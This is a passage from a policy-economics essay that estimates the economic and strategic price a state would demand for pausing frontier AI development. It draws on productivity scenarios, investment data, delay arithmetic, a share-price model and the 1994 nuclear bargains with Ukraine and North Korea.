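Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, and that using it would be profitable in 23% of them within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of GDP. In those tasks AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the work, so the total cost falls by about 14%. A 14% saving on 4.6% of the economy is a gain of about two-thirds of a percent:

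0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

This is a gain over ten years in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. GDP would rise slightly more, by about 1% in total according to MIT Sloan, because companies also invest more when returns are higher.

Because the formula multiplies the four numbers, moderate disagreements about each produce a large disagreement about the result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year with inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%.

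Acemoglu's inputs described the AI of 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, points out that newer models can complete much longer software tasks. The most recent estimate of this type, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic's research institute and describes three possible paths for the United States up to 2030. AI does 4% of all tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The saving per task also grows across the scenarios, from about a quarter of the cost to more than half. Total factor productivity rises by 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%, respectively.

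In Anthropic's three scenarios, GDP ends up 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Unemployment reaches nearly 12% in the extreme scenario, so the economy isn't growing by employing more people. Most of the difference between the 13.4% and the 32% has to come from extra capital, such as data centres. The scenarios are not forecasts. Anthropic released them with a tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

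Companies' expectations are closest to the substantial scenario. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years, or just under 0.5% a year, compared with 0.5% in the substantial scenario. But nearly all of AI's value is still to come. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. Carollo and colleagues find only a small effect on national productivity so far, and think the recent pickup in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

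Counting tasks measures only the savings on work people already do, which is its main weakness. Martens (2024) observes in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* that the method hardly covers mental work that humans cannot do at all. Carollo and colleagues give examples of AI speeding up research, including its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If AI brings new medicines or materials, their value would come on top of the savings.

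### What companies' spending implies

Companies are investing as if the gain will be much larger than Acemoglu thought. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, and calculates how much more productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

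They begin with the equipment the companies owned before the boom. AI equipment loses about 25% of its value each year. If $155 billion was just enough to replace what wore out in 2022, the companies owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion. Part of that replaces old equipment, and the rest is enough to raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, which is 2.7 times what they started with:

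(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7.

The 0.75 is the share of the original equipment that survives the first year. The 1.75 is the new stock plus replacements for a quarter of it in each of three years. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so the managers are behaving as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. The AI sector made up about 3% of US output before the boom. Making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP.

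Wachter and Wachter get their higher figures by assuming that AI has a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP | Extra US output a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $1.7 trillion |
| One | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $6.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $18.3 trillion |

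The paper's introduction gives a GDP gain of about 40% for the top scenario, but its abstract, results and conclusion give 58%. The larger figure is consistent with the paper's growth assumptions, because three jumps in all make the sector 19.5 times as large, and a sector that starts at 3.1% of output then adds 57% to GDP.

The dollar column applies the percentages to the 2026 US economy, but the model measures growth from the economy before the boom. With 2022 GDP of $25.5 trillion as the base, the range would be $1.4 trillion to $14.8 trillion. Replacing equipment would also use some of the extra output, $441 billion a year in the lowest scenario and $3.2 trillion in the highest.

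Only the 5.4% comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because 50% represents the greatest uncertainty, and no measurement supports it over 20% or 80%. The 58% would result if AI made the same leap twice more in two years.

Even the 5.4% depends on managers being right. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed, and AI companies may be making the same mistake. They may also be racing each other. If each expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than customers can pay for. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The jump needed to justify its spending is then 2.0 for Amazon, 6.1 for Oracle, and in between for the other three. Racing alone therefore doesn't explain the spending, but the test can't rule out that all five are too optimistic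 about the technology.

Martens looked at a similar gap between costs and benefits in 2024 and drew the opposite lesson. Martens argued that investment might dry up unless productivity across advanced economies grew by 3% a year, the rate needed to sustain the rise in AI costs to 2030. So far investment has kept rising. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reported in December that the largest data-centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. If they spent all of that increase in 2027, the formula would give a jump of 2.8 instead of 2.7. But the economists in the same survey thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of the next US recession.

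Another problem, particularly for side payments, is that the model compares the five companies' total investment with US output alone. The companies build data centres and sell their services all over the world, so some of the gain that would justify the spending will appear in other countries' GDP.

### If AI can do most of the work

Much larger gains are possible in theory if AI replaces most human labour. In an ordinary economy, building more machines brings smaller and smaller returns because there are only so many people to work with them. If AI systems and robots can do the work themselves, that limit disappears. Suppose that $100 of AI and robots produces $50 of output a year, that $10 of the equipment wears out each year, and that the owners reinvest half the output. They spend $25 on new equipment, of which $10 makes up for wear, so the stock grows by 15% a year and output grows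 with it:

growth = (0.5 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 15%.

The inputs are invented, but the result matches the 15% annual growth that Fortune reports for Anthropic's extreme scenario. If AI does the research too, each machine becomes more productive and growth keeps speeding up. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several models of this type. In one by Korinek (2024), productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) gave roughly even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100 if AI could broadly substitute for human workers.

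Wachter and Wachter estimate the value of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei predicts. They treat it as 300 million extra workers, each adding $175,000 a year, the average for people who do mental work. The total is $52 trillion a year, more than one and a half times the US economy. The extra workers would nearly triple the US labour force, which is about 170 million people. The last of the 300 million would probably add less than an average worker does today, since researchers need laboratories and engineers need factories.

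These models show how fast an economy could grow once AI can do nearly everything, but the few things it can't do, or can't do quickly, may hold back the rest. Electricity, chips and construction all take time. The models also measure output rather than what a government cares about. If wages collapse or one worker in eight loses their job, leaders might value the extra output at less than its full dollar amount and so accept less to give it up.

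### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal but the economy to change only a little. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with accurate track records and 401 members of the public about the future of the US economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, while typical government and private forecasts were about 2.0%. If AI explains the whole half-point difference, it adds about 2.5% to GDP over five years.

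The economists also considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They gave it a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in this scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year in the late 2020s. Compared with growth of 2.0% a year, that would make GDP 6.5% higher after five years. By 2050, GDP would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the economists' overall forecast. AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s.

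The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The labour-replacement models mostly leave this delay out. But the main weakness of surveys like this one is that forecasters who rely on history will miss a change that has no precedent.

The survey closed in February 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so 14% may already be too low. But raising it would not change the economists' estimates much, because they expected moderate growth even if rapid progress were certain. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Two governments could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still value it very differently.

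More recent surveys have had similar results. In the December 2026 forecasts reported by Econbrowser, macroeconomists expect growth close to what other professional forecasters predict, with no sign of a sudden acceleration.

### Revenues and share prices

Companies' revenues show that customers are willing to pay for AI. Microsoft's AI business was earning $37 billion a year in early 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to company filings that Wachter and Wachter collected. Oracle's customers had signed contracts for $553 billion of future services, much of it for AI. That total was over four times the previous year's.

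But adding up revenues counts some money twice. When a customer pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power, both companies record a sale. Revenue forecasts can be even more misleading. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, told investors in May 2026 that the market for its AI products could be worth $26.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion was an outside estimate of the size of the entire digital economy. Wachter and Wachter treat the total as a ceiling on what the industry could sell, since a company's possible market is usually far larger than its sales.

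A company's market value is roughly the present value of the profits that investors expect it to make, so share prices don't measure what the country or users gain. Suppose an AI company sells a service for $50 billion a year that costs $40 billion to provide. If investors expect the $10 billion annual profit to continue forever, the company is worth $200 billion at a 5% discount rate. If the service saves its customers $150 billion a year, they are $100 billion a year better off after paying for it. That gain is ten times the company's profit, but the company's share price does not include it.

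The country where the company is based gets only part of this. If half the customers live abroad, $50 billion of the users' gain goes to other countries. If the company took $4 billion of its profit from older software firms at home, the country's net gain in profit is $6 billion. The national gain is then $56 billion a year, with a present value of $1.1 trillion, although the company is worth $200 billion. The national gain would be smaller if foreigners owned some of the shares. A country with no AI company could still gain billions as a customer. Competition widens the gap between what AI companies are worth and what countries gain from them, because a price war lowers the companies' value and makes their users richer.

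Market values can still tell us something about what investors expect in the long run. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to Econbrowser. In May 2026 shares in the index paid dividends of about 1% of their price. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation. Investors must then expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. If AI is the only cause of that growth, the chance of another 2.7-fold jump after 2030 is about 4% a year. On average, AI would then add 30% to GDP by 2050 if no further jump had come by 2030, and 231% if two had.

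This probably overstates AI's effect. Dividends also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, and the 1% excludes the money that many companies return to shareholders by buying back shares. If AI caused only half of the expected growth, the chance of a jump would be 2% a year. The result matters mainly for a ban or a very long halt.

### From the United States to other countries

Nearly all of these estimates describe the United States, but a fund would have to compensate each country for its own loss. MIT Sloan mentions older estimates for the whole world of $7 trillion over ten years (7% of world GDP) from Goldman Sachs and $17.1–25.6 trillion a year (17–26% of the same GDP) from McKinsey. These are too broad to help because they don't show how much any particular country would receive.

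Karger and colleagues report that the OECD expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in countries whose economies involve a lot of work that AI can do. Over ten years, that would raise output per worker by between 4% and 14%.

Poorer countries would probably gain a smaller share of GDP. In the task formula, the gain depends on how much of the economy AI can affect and how widely companies use it. The inputs from Anthropic's substantial scenario give a productivity gain of 3.2%. If AI could affect half as much of the economy and companies used it half as widely, the gain would fall to a quarter of that, or 0.8%. Research by the International Monetary Fund suggests that adoption does differ in this way. Countries with more capital, better skills and better digital infrastructure adopt AI earlier and gain more, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*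 (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

The same article reports a *Financial Times* survey, published in October 2026, in which 54% of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe thought that many or nearly all of the G20 economies would gain significantly from AI over the next ten years. The article argues that a factory can reduce defects with software it buys, without owning a model or a chip, so the countries that build AI and the countries that profit from it need not be the same. Korinek and Stiglitz were less hopeful in 2021, arguing that AI would concentrate profits in the richest economies and make it harder for poor countries to catch up by the route that worked in the twentieth century. Both views could be right, since a country can gain from using AI while its exporters lose business to foreign companies that use it better.

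### A range for the total value

A reasonable low value is 1% of GDP a year by around 2030. Acemoglu's method gives this figure for GDP, and it could still prove roughly right if companies are slow to change how they work. A middle value of 8% is close to Anthropic's substantial scenario, within the OECD's ten-year range, and a little above what the investment data imply without further jumps. Most economists expect less, but their forecasts make little allowance for the progress of 2026.

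The high value is 32%, from the scenario in which AI does nearly a third of all work. Wachter and Wachter's 58% is also possible, but it requires two more large jumps in quick succession, and the odds they give for those jumps are a guess. None of the values includes AI's military importance, which a state would count separately as part of its strategic loss, S.

These are yearly amounts. If the middle gain lasted forever without growing, its present value to the United States at a 5% discount rate would be about $50 trillion. Readers can use the last row of the table to make rough estimates for other countries, though the low column is a better guide than the middle one for poorer countries.

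| Gain from AI, % of GDP unless stated | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task counts from 2024, productivity over ten years | 0.7 | – | 6.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, by 2030 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Wachter and Wachter, by 2030 | 5.4 | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, over five years | 2.5 | – | 6.5 |
| OECD, high-exposure countries, output per worker over ten years | 4 | – | 14 |
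| **Range for total value, a year by around 2030** | **1** | **8** | **32** |
| The same for the United States | $0.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| The same for each $1 trillion of a country's GDP | $10 billion | $80 billion | $320 billion |

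## How much of that value a state would lose by holding back

The economic loss, L, is a country's income if it carries on with frontier AI minus its income if it holds back, not the difference in income between having AI and having none.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices, at $34.1 trillion in its modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. If the United States were heading for the substantial scenario and a pause left it in the modest one, it would lose $2.2 trillion of AI's $2.8 trillion total value in 2030. If it were heading for the extreme scenario and a pause left it in the substantial one, it would lose $8.1 trillion of $10.9 trillion. The loss would be smaller if existing models could do more than these examples assume.

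### What a country keeps

A country that stops training frontier models can keep using the ones it has. Guthmann (2026) writes in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* that companies could still adjust existing models with a little extra training, improve the software around them, run them more cheaply and reorganise work to suit them. Guthmann found no good analysis of how much growth this would preserve.

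One estimate by Anthropic comes close to an answer, because it assumes that AI doesn't improve for ten years. Existing models could still nearly double US productivity growth, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the whole economy adopts AI, and it leaves out the time people spend checking the results. But most executives say AI has not yet changed productivity at their firms, so companies could probably keep gaining productivity from existing models for years.

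Timing weakens this point somewhat. Korinek and colleagues find that their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a pause that began in 2028 would fall in the years when better models start to matter most. Existing models would also be a poor substitute during a very long halt. RAND, an American research organisation, ran simulations from 2025 to 2045 comparing an economy with AI agents that can work on their own to one with narrow AI tools. The economy with agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which would make it roughly twice the size of the other after twenty years.

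If one state pauses while others continue, its companies can rent newer models from abroad. The state loses its own developers' profits and pays fees to foreign ones, but its factories and hospitals keep most of the benefit of using the models. If every frontier developer pauses, there are no newer models to rent, so a joint pause raises L for the states that take part. But it reduces the other half of the price, which is their loss of position relative to rivals.

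A state can ask to be paid only for what it loses by signing. If the United States and China both pause, a country with no frontier developer will go without better models whether it signs or not, so it can't charge for that loss. The same reasoning lowers the price for a country close behind the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after twelve months and then has only its own research to rely on. The numbers are illustrative, but staying outside a pause would also be worth less to a real follower than its current rate of progress suggests.

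### The cost of a delay

Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to a country's growth, and a two-year pause removes that point while it lasts. Output ends up 2% below the path it would have followed. If the country never makes up the difference, it loses 2% of GDP every year from then on.

GDP keeps growing, so 2% of it is a larger sum each year. The simplest way to allow for this is to subtract the growth rate from the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% and ordinary growth of 2%, the *growth-adjusted discount rate* is 3%, and the present value of the loss is

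0.02 ÷ 0.03 = 0.67 of a year's GDP.

For a $20 trillion economy, that is $13.3 trillion.

Now suppose the gap closes steadily over the ten years after the pause. The average gap is 1%, so the losses add up to 10% of a year's GDP. Discounting reduces that to 9%, or $1.8 trillion. Both sums leave out the two years in which the gap opens. Including them changes the results slightly, to $12.9 trillion and $2.1 trillion.

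| Present value of the loss for a $20 trillion economy, if AI adds one point a year to growth | Country never catches up | Gap closes over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One-year pause | $6.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Two-year pause | $13.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Five-year pause | $33.3 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

A state that catches up after the pause loses about one-seventh as much as one that never does. Catching up reduces the loss more than shortening the pause from five years to one. A state negotiating its payment would therefore have a strong incentive to claim that the damage was permanent.

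One percentage point of extra growth a year is a reasonable middle assumption. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected US growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid, against 2.5% in their overall forecast. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the forecast with slow progress was 2%, so the difference between fast and slow AI is about a point and a half. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think 4–5% growth over the next 10 to 15 years is a much more reasonable baseline than the double-digit rates some AI developers predict. That is two to three points above today's rate, so the losses in the table would be two to three times as large.

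The figures would be lower if companies could get half of the extra point by making better use of existing models. The two-year pause would then cost $6.7 trillion without any catching up and $0.9 trillion with it.

Whether a country catches up depends partly on computer chips. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power doubles every six months even while a laboratory pauses. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. If it pauses first and then resumes with its usual share of the chips, these assumptions give

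finishing month = 12 × log₂(2^(months of pause ÷ 12) + 1.83),

where 1.83 represents the research that has to be done. With no pause the result is 18. A one-year pause gives 23, a delay of only five months, because the laboratory resumes with twice the research capacity. A two-year pause gives 30.5, a delay of just over a year.

The faster catch-up would benefit the state being paid, but the payers would get only a one-year delay for the two-year pause they bought. They would still get two years of safety research before development resumed. The one-year figure also depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the old rate while they aren't allowed to train frontier models. If companies cut their orders, they would resume with less computing power and the delay would be longer.

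### Whether small losses compound into trillions

A common argument against slowing AI is that even a slight loss of growth is enormously expensive. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy (2026) calculates what the United States would gain if income per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, with growth then returning to 2%. GDP per person is about $90,000, so each person would gain $90 a year. For 340 million people that is $30.6 billion a year, or $765 billion over the 25 years that the average American has left to work.

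Clancy then adds the value of health gains. American life expectancy has typically risen by about 0.1 years a year. If progress is 5% faster for one year, people gain 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The lowest value the US health department uses for a year of life is $282,000, which makes the gain worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in all. This brings the total to $1.2 trillion. A more detailed model, which discounts later benefits and counts people not yet born, gives the same figure.

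Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, cited the essay in June 2026 in arguing that small growth losses from slowing AI would compound into trillions. A two-year pause that lowers growth by one percentage point a year is twenty times Clancy's example, so it would cost the United States about $25 trillion, of which $15 trillion is income. The method also suits side payments well, because Clancy values progress by the cost of endowing a fund that could compensate people for going without it, which is close to the definition of L.

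The calculation assumes that the country never recovers lost ground. Clancy compares faster progress to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. This assumption holds if AI adds a percentage point to growth every year indefinitely. But if AI's contribution eventually levels off, a country that started two years late reaches the same yearly gain two years later, so it loses roughly that gain multiplied by the length of the delay.

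Suppose AI raises GDP by 8% in total, one point a year for eight years. In a $20 trillion economy the full gain is worth $1.6 trillion a year, so a two-year delay costs $3.2 trillion, or $2.8 trillion when the loss is spread over time and discounted. That is about a fifth of the $13.3 trillion the same pause would cost if the gap lasted forever. The loss comes from a large gain arriving late, and it does not compound.

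Gan's model of a laboratory's customers gives a similar result. In one version, the laboratory spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, serves nobody, and then develops its models exactly a year late. Customers lose 51% of the value of the services they would have received over two years, but only 4.7% over five years. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the five-year value is much larger, but about four-fifths of the five-year loss falls in the first two years. The loss shrinks so quickly because capability in the model stops at a ceiling, which the laboratory reaches with or without the delay.

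The reply is stronger if businesses adopt AI as gradually as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect. They would still be adopting older models when a two-year pause ended, so the pause might hardly delay them. The reply is weaker if AI's most valuable use is speeding up research, because each discovery then leads to others, with no apparent limit.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay about progress in general, considers how delay affects the far future. If an outside event, such as the death of the sun, will end civilisation on a fixed date, a year's delay means one year fewer at the highest standard of living. If civilisation's own technology will end it, a delay postpones the end as well, and people get an extra year. The essay doesn't say which is more likely. The distinction has little effect on L, because at a 5% discount rate anything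 that far away is worth almost nothing today. It matters more for the risk benefit, R, because the case for a pause depends on the second possibility.

### A model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 an investor published a model of how a two-year pause would affect share prices and AI revenue. Unlike the sums above, it covers what might happen on the day the pause is announced.

In the model, governments act in late 2027 after job losses and some alarming accidents. From the start of 2028, an international agency limits data centres to roughly the level needed for the best AI released in 2026. AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal rate, and spending on training falls by 90%. Cheaper computing power slightly increases demand for existing models, and robotics is almost unaffected. When the pause ends in 2030, regulation holds AI progress to half the unregulated rate.

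The model assumes that, without a pause, US growth rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040. This is the investor's guess at what markets will believe in 2028, and it is higher than anything in the surveys. Interest rates in 2029 are 11% without a pause and 7% with one. The lower rates support share prices, which offsets part of the damage from a pause.

| | Fall at once, $ trillion | Fall at once | Fall after a year |
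|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 4.5 | 56% | 50% |
| Large data-centre companies | 7.5 | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier AI companies | 2.1 | 69% | 64% |
| Companies selling AI applications | 1.7 | 44% | 34% |
| All other companies in the S&P 500 | 4.2 | 12% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **20.0** | **27.8%** | **17.6%** |

The length of the pause makes very little difference to the fall in the S&P 500, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause, 27.8% for two years and 29.6% for four. Most of the fall comes from reactions that any pause would set off. Panic and forced selling by investors who bought shares with borrowed money account for nearly all of the fall in companies unrelated to AI. Investors also conclude that regulators will never allow full speed again, however short the pause.

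If the investor's result is right and fear of permanent regulation causes much of the fall in share prices, a treaty with clear and believable terms for resuming development would reduce that fall at no cost to the payers. Share prices would also be a bad guide to the price of each extra year of restraint. The model implies that a state could extend a pause from one year to four for almost nothing, but by the delay arithmetic it would lose about four times as much income from a four-year pause as from a one-year pause.

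The largest figure in the results is $112 trillion of forgone AI revenue, in present value. At most $1.8 trillion of that falls during the two years of the pause. The rest comes afterwards, as the gap between revenue with and without a pause widens. By 2040 the industry earns $201 trillion a year without a pause, which is more than the whole world produces today, and $26 trillion with one. If the pause only delayed the original growth path by two years, revenue in 2040 would be $101 trillion. Slower growth after 2030 lowers it by another $75 trillion, so a good part of the loss comes from permanent regulation rather than the pause.

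Lost revenue also overstates lost income, because AI companies use chips, electricity and workers that could produce something else. Suppose $100 of AI revenue requires $70 of these resources, which could earn $60 elsewhere during a pause. The companies would lose $100 in sales, but the economy would lose only $40 in income. At that invented ratio, $112 trillion of lost revenue becomes $45 trillion of lost income. The industry's sales are worldwide, so only part of the loss would fall on any one state. But revenue leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. That gain could be large, so revenue isn't a reliable upper limit on the whole loss.

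The model also assumes that share prices in 2027 will not be a bubble. But Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 17% below its October 2026 peak, and AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a pause (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). If that happens, there would already be less to lose when a pause began in 2028. A payee might blame the pause for the whole decline, so the payers would need an agreed forecast of what would have happened without it.

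### Losses of firms and investors

A fund that paid for lost GDP and also paid shareholders for their losses would pay for some of the same income twice, because share prices reflect expected profits, which are part of GDP.

Suppose that restraint costs a country $100 billion of output a year forever, of which $60 billion would have gone to workers and $40 billion to shareholders. At a 5% discount rate, the country loses $2 trillion, which is the right figure for L. This already includes the $800 billion fall in the value of the shares, which is the present value of the lost profits, so adding that to get $2.8 trillion would count it twice. If the country were paid $2 trillion, its government could compensate the shareholders in full and have $1.2 trillion left for everyone else.

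The investor's model contains a similar error. It lists an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $840 trillion, more than eleven times the value of the S&P 500. That is 7.5 times the $112 trillion of revenue forgone over all the years to 2040. The model appears to have multiplied that total by a price-to-sales ratio, which is meant for one year's revenue. The share price forecast doesn't use the $840 trillion figure.

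Counting the same gain twice could nearly double the bill, because most of the gain from AI may go to the owners of capital. Workers receive about 60% of US income today. In Anthropic's extreme scenario their share drops to 45%, but the economy is so much larger that their total income in 2030 is about the same as it would be without AI. Almost all of the extra $10.9 trillion goes to the owners of capital. Even in the substantial scenario, workers get around a tenth of the gain.

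Some stock market losses don't make the country poorer, because they fall on foreign shareholders or are matched by gains at rival domestic firms. When frightened investors sell shares that recover within a year, the country has lost no output. But profits that a company earns abroad may not appear in its home country's GDP, so a fund should add them separately or measure national income instead.

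Falling share prices can still cause a real loss if people feel poorer and spend less. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) cites an estimate that stock-market wealth accounted for about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025. If households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a $20 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or about 2% of US GDP. A fund might reasonably count the resulting loss of output, but not the $20 trillion as well. Lower interest rates could prevent some of this loss. Lower AI investment would directly reduce US GDP by less than the fall in investment, because the United States imports much of the equipment.

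Whether a state has to compensate its own companies is mainly a political question. The acceptance rule describes a government that weighs the whole country's gains and losses, but the losses from restraint would fall mostly on a few very large companies, while the added safety would be spread over everyone. A government that joined without payment because R was high would have to tax the rest of the country to compensate the companies, or else overcome their opposition. If it promised compensation, it would be wise to cover only investments made before talks began, as the ozone fund did with existing factories. Otherwise companies could build data centres just to be paid for leaving them idle.

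Some of the losses would fall on countries that gave up nothing. Capital Economics thinks a retreat in AI investment would slow US growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services holds up. It thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, are more likely to suffer (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). A fund that paid only for restraint would owe them nothing for lost sales, but those losses would give both governments a reason to oppose the agreement.

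## What strategic advantage is worth, and what past bargains reveal

A payee would want compensation for its strategic loss, S, as well as its lost income. S is always a loss relative to other states. If every army in the world doubled in strength, no country would gain on any other. Likewise, a state that holds back from frontier AI loses position only if its rivals hold back less.

S is the sum of money that would leave a government as content with the weaker position as with the stronger one. Nobody trades such positions, so S has no market price. But governments have accepted payment to give up weapons programmes, and have also refused it, and each choice puts a limit on what the programme was worth to them.

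### Reading a price from a bargain

Rearranging the acceptance rule, T ≥ L + S − R, gives a limit on S for each choice a state makes:

- If it accepts T, then S ≤ T − L + R.
- If it refuses T, then S > T − L + R.
- If it bears a cost C to keep the programme, then S ≥ C − L + R.

Suppose a state refuses $5 billion to give up a weapons programme, then accepts $20 billion two years later. The programme earns nothing and would cost $1 billion to continue, so L is minus $1 billion. If R is zero, S lies between $6 billion and $21 billion.

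T has to include everything the state gets by agreeing, such as an end to sanctions or to a threat of attack. It can therefore be much larger than what the payers spend. Lifting an embargo might be worth $50 billion to the country under it and cost the governments that imposed it almost nothing. T also depends on what the state believed at the time. A government that thought the payers had an even chance of breaking a $10 billion promise would have valued it at $5 billion.

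Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because their value also depends on what rivals have. They bring in no income, so nearly all of the price is S.

### Ukraine, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the world's third-largest arsenal, remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and cancelled part of its debt for oil and gas. Estimates at the time valued the uranium in the warheads at about $1 billion. The United States promised $700 million in aid, half of it for dismantling missiles and their silos. In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but none committed to defending it.

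The last nuclear warhead left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In peace talks since 2025, Ukraine has asked for legally binding security guarantees.

The money and fuel came to about $1.7 billion, or $900,000 a warhead. That probably understates the value of a working nuclear arsenal, because Ukraine sold something closer to a chance of becoming a nuclear power. Russia held the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed its own control system and an industry to maintain the warheads. It would also have faced isolation at a time when inflation had passed 4,000% a year. Its price was at most the money and fuel plus whatever the promises seemed to be worth in 1994, which was presumably much more than they seemed to be worth in 2022.

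### North Korea, 1994

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, let inspectors monitor the site and promised to dismantle it eventually. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to build North Korea two nuclear power reactors at a cost of about $4.6 billion. Until the first one was running, the country would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, worth around $50 million. The United States also offered a formal assurance that it would not attack with nuclear weapons, and a gradual return to normal relations.

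North Korea was to repay the reactors' $4.6 billion cost without interest over twenty years, with nothing due in the first three. At a discount rate of 5%, those repayments would be worth $2.6 billion on the day the reactors were finished, so the loan included a gift of $2 billion. But North Korea had defaulted on its foreign debts and could hardly have borrowed elsewhere at any interest rate, so its government may have seen most of the $4.6 billion as a gift. With nine years of oil, the offer was worth somewhere between $2.3 billion and $5 billion, plus the diplomatic promises.

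North Korea accepted, which would normally show that its price was no higher than the offer. But in 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb, and stopped the oil. The reactors were years behind schedule by then, and the consortium never finished them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. By 2025 it had about fifty warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

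When a state takes the money and cheats, we learn only its price for appearing to comply. North Korea agreed to freeze one programme that inspectors could see, and its price for giving up nuclear weapons altogether may have been well above $5 billion even then. Alternatively, it may have been willing to stop for good if the United States delivered the reactors and normal relations on time, and kept enrichment as insurance in case that didn't happen. We can't tell which explanation is right, because neither side did everything it had promised.

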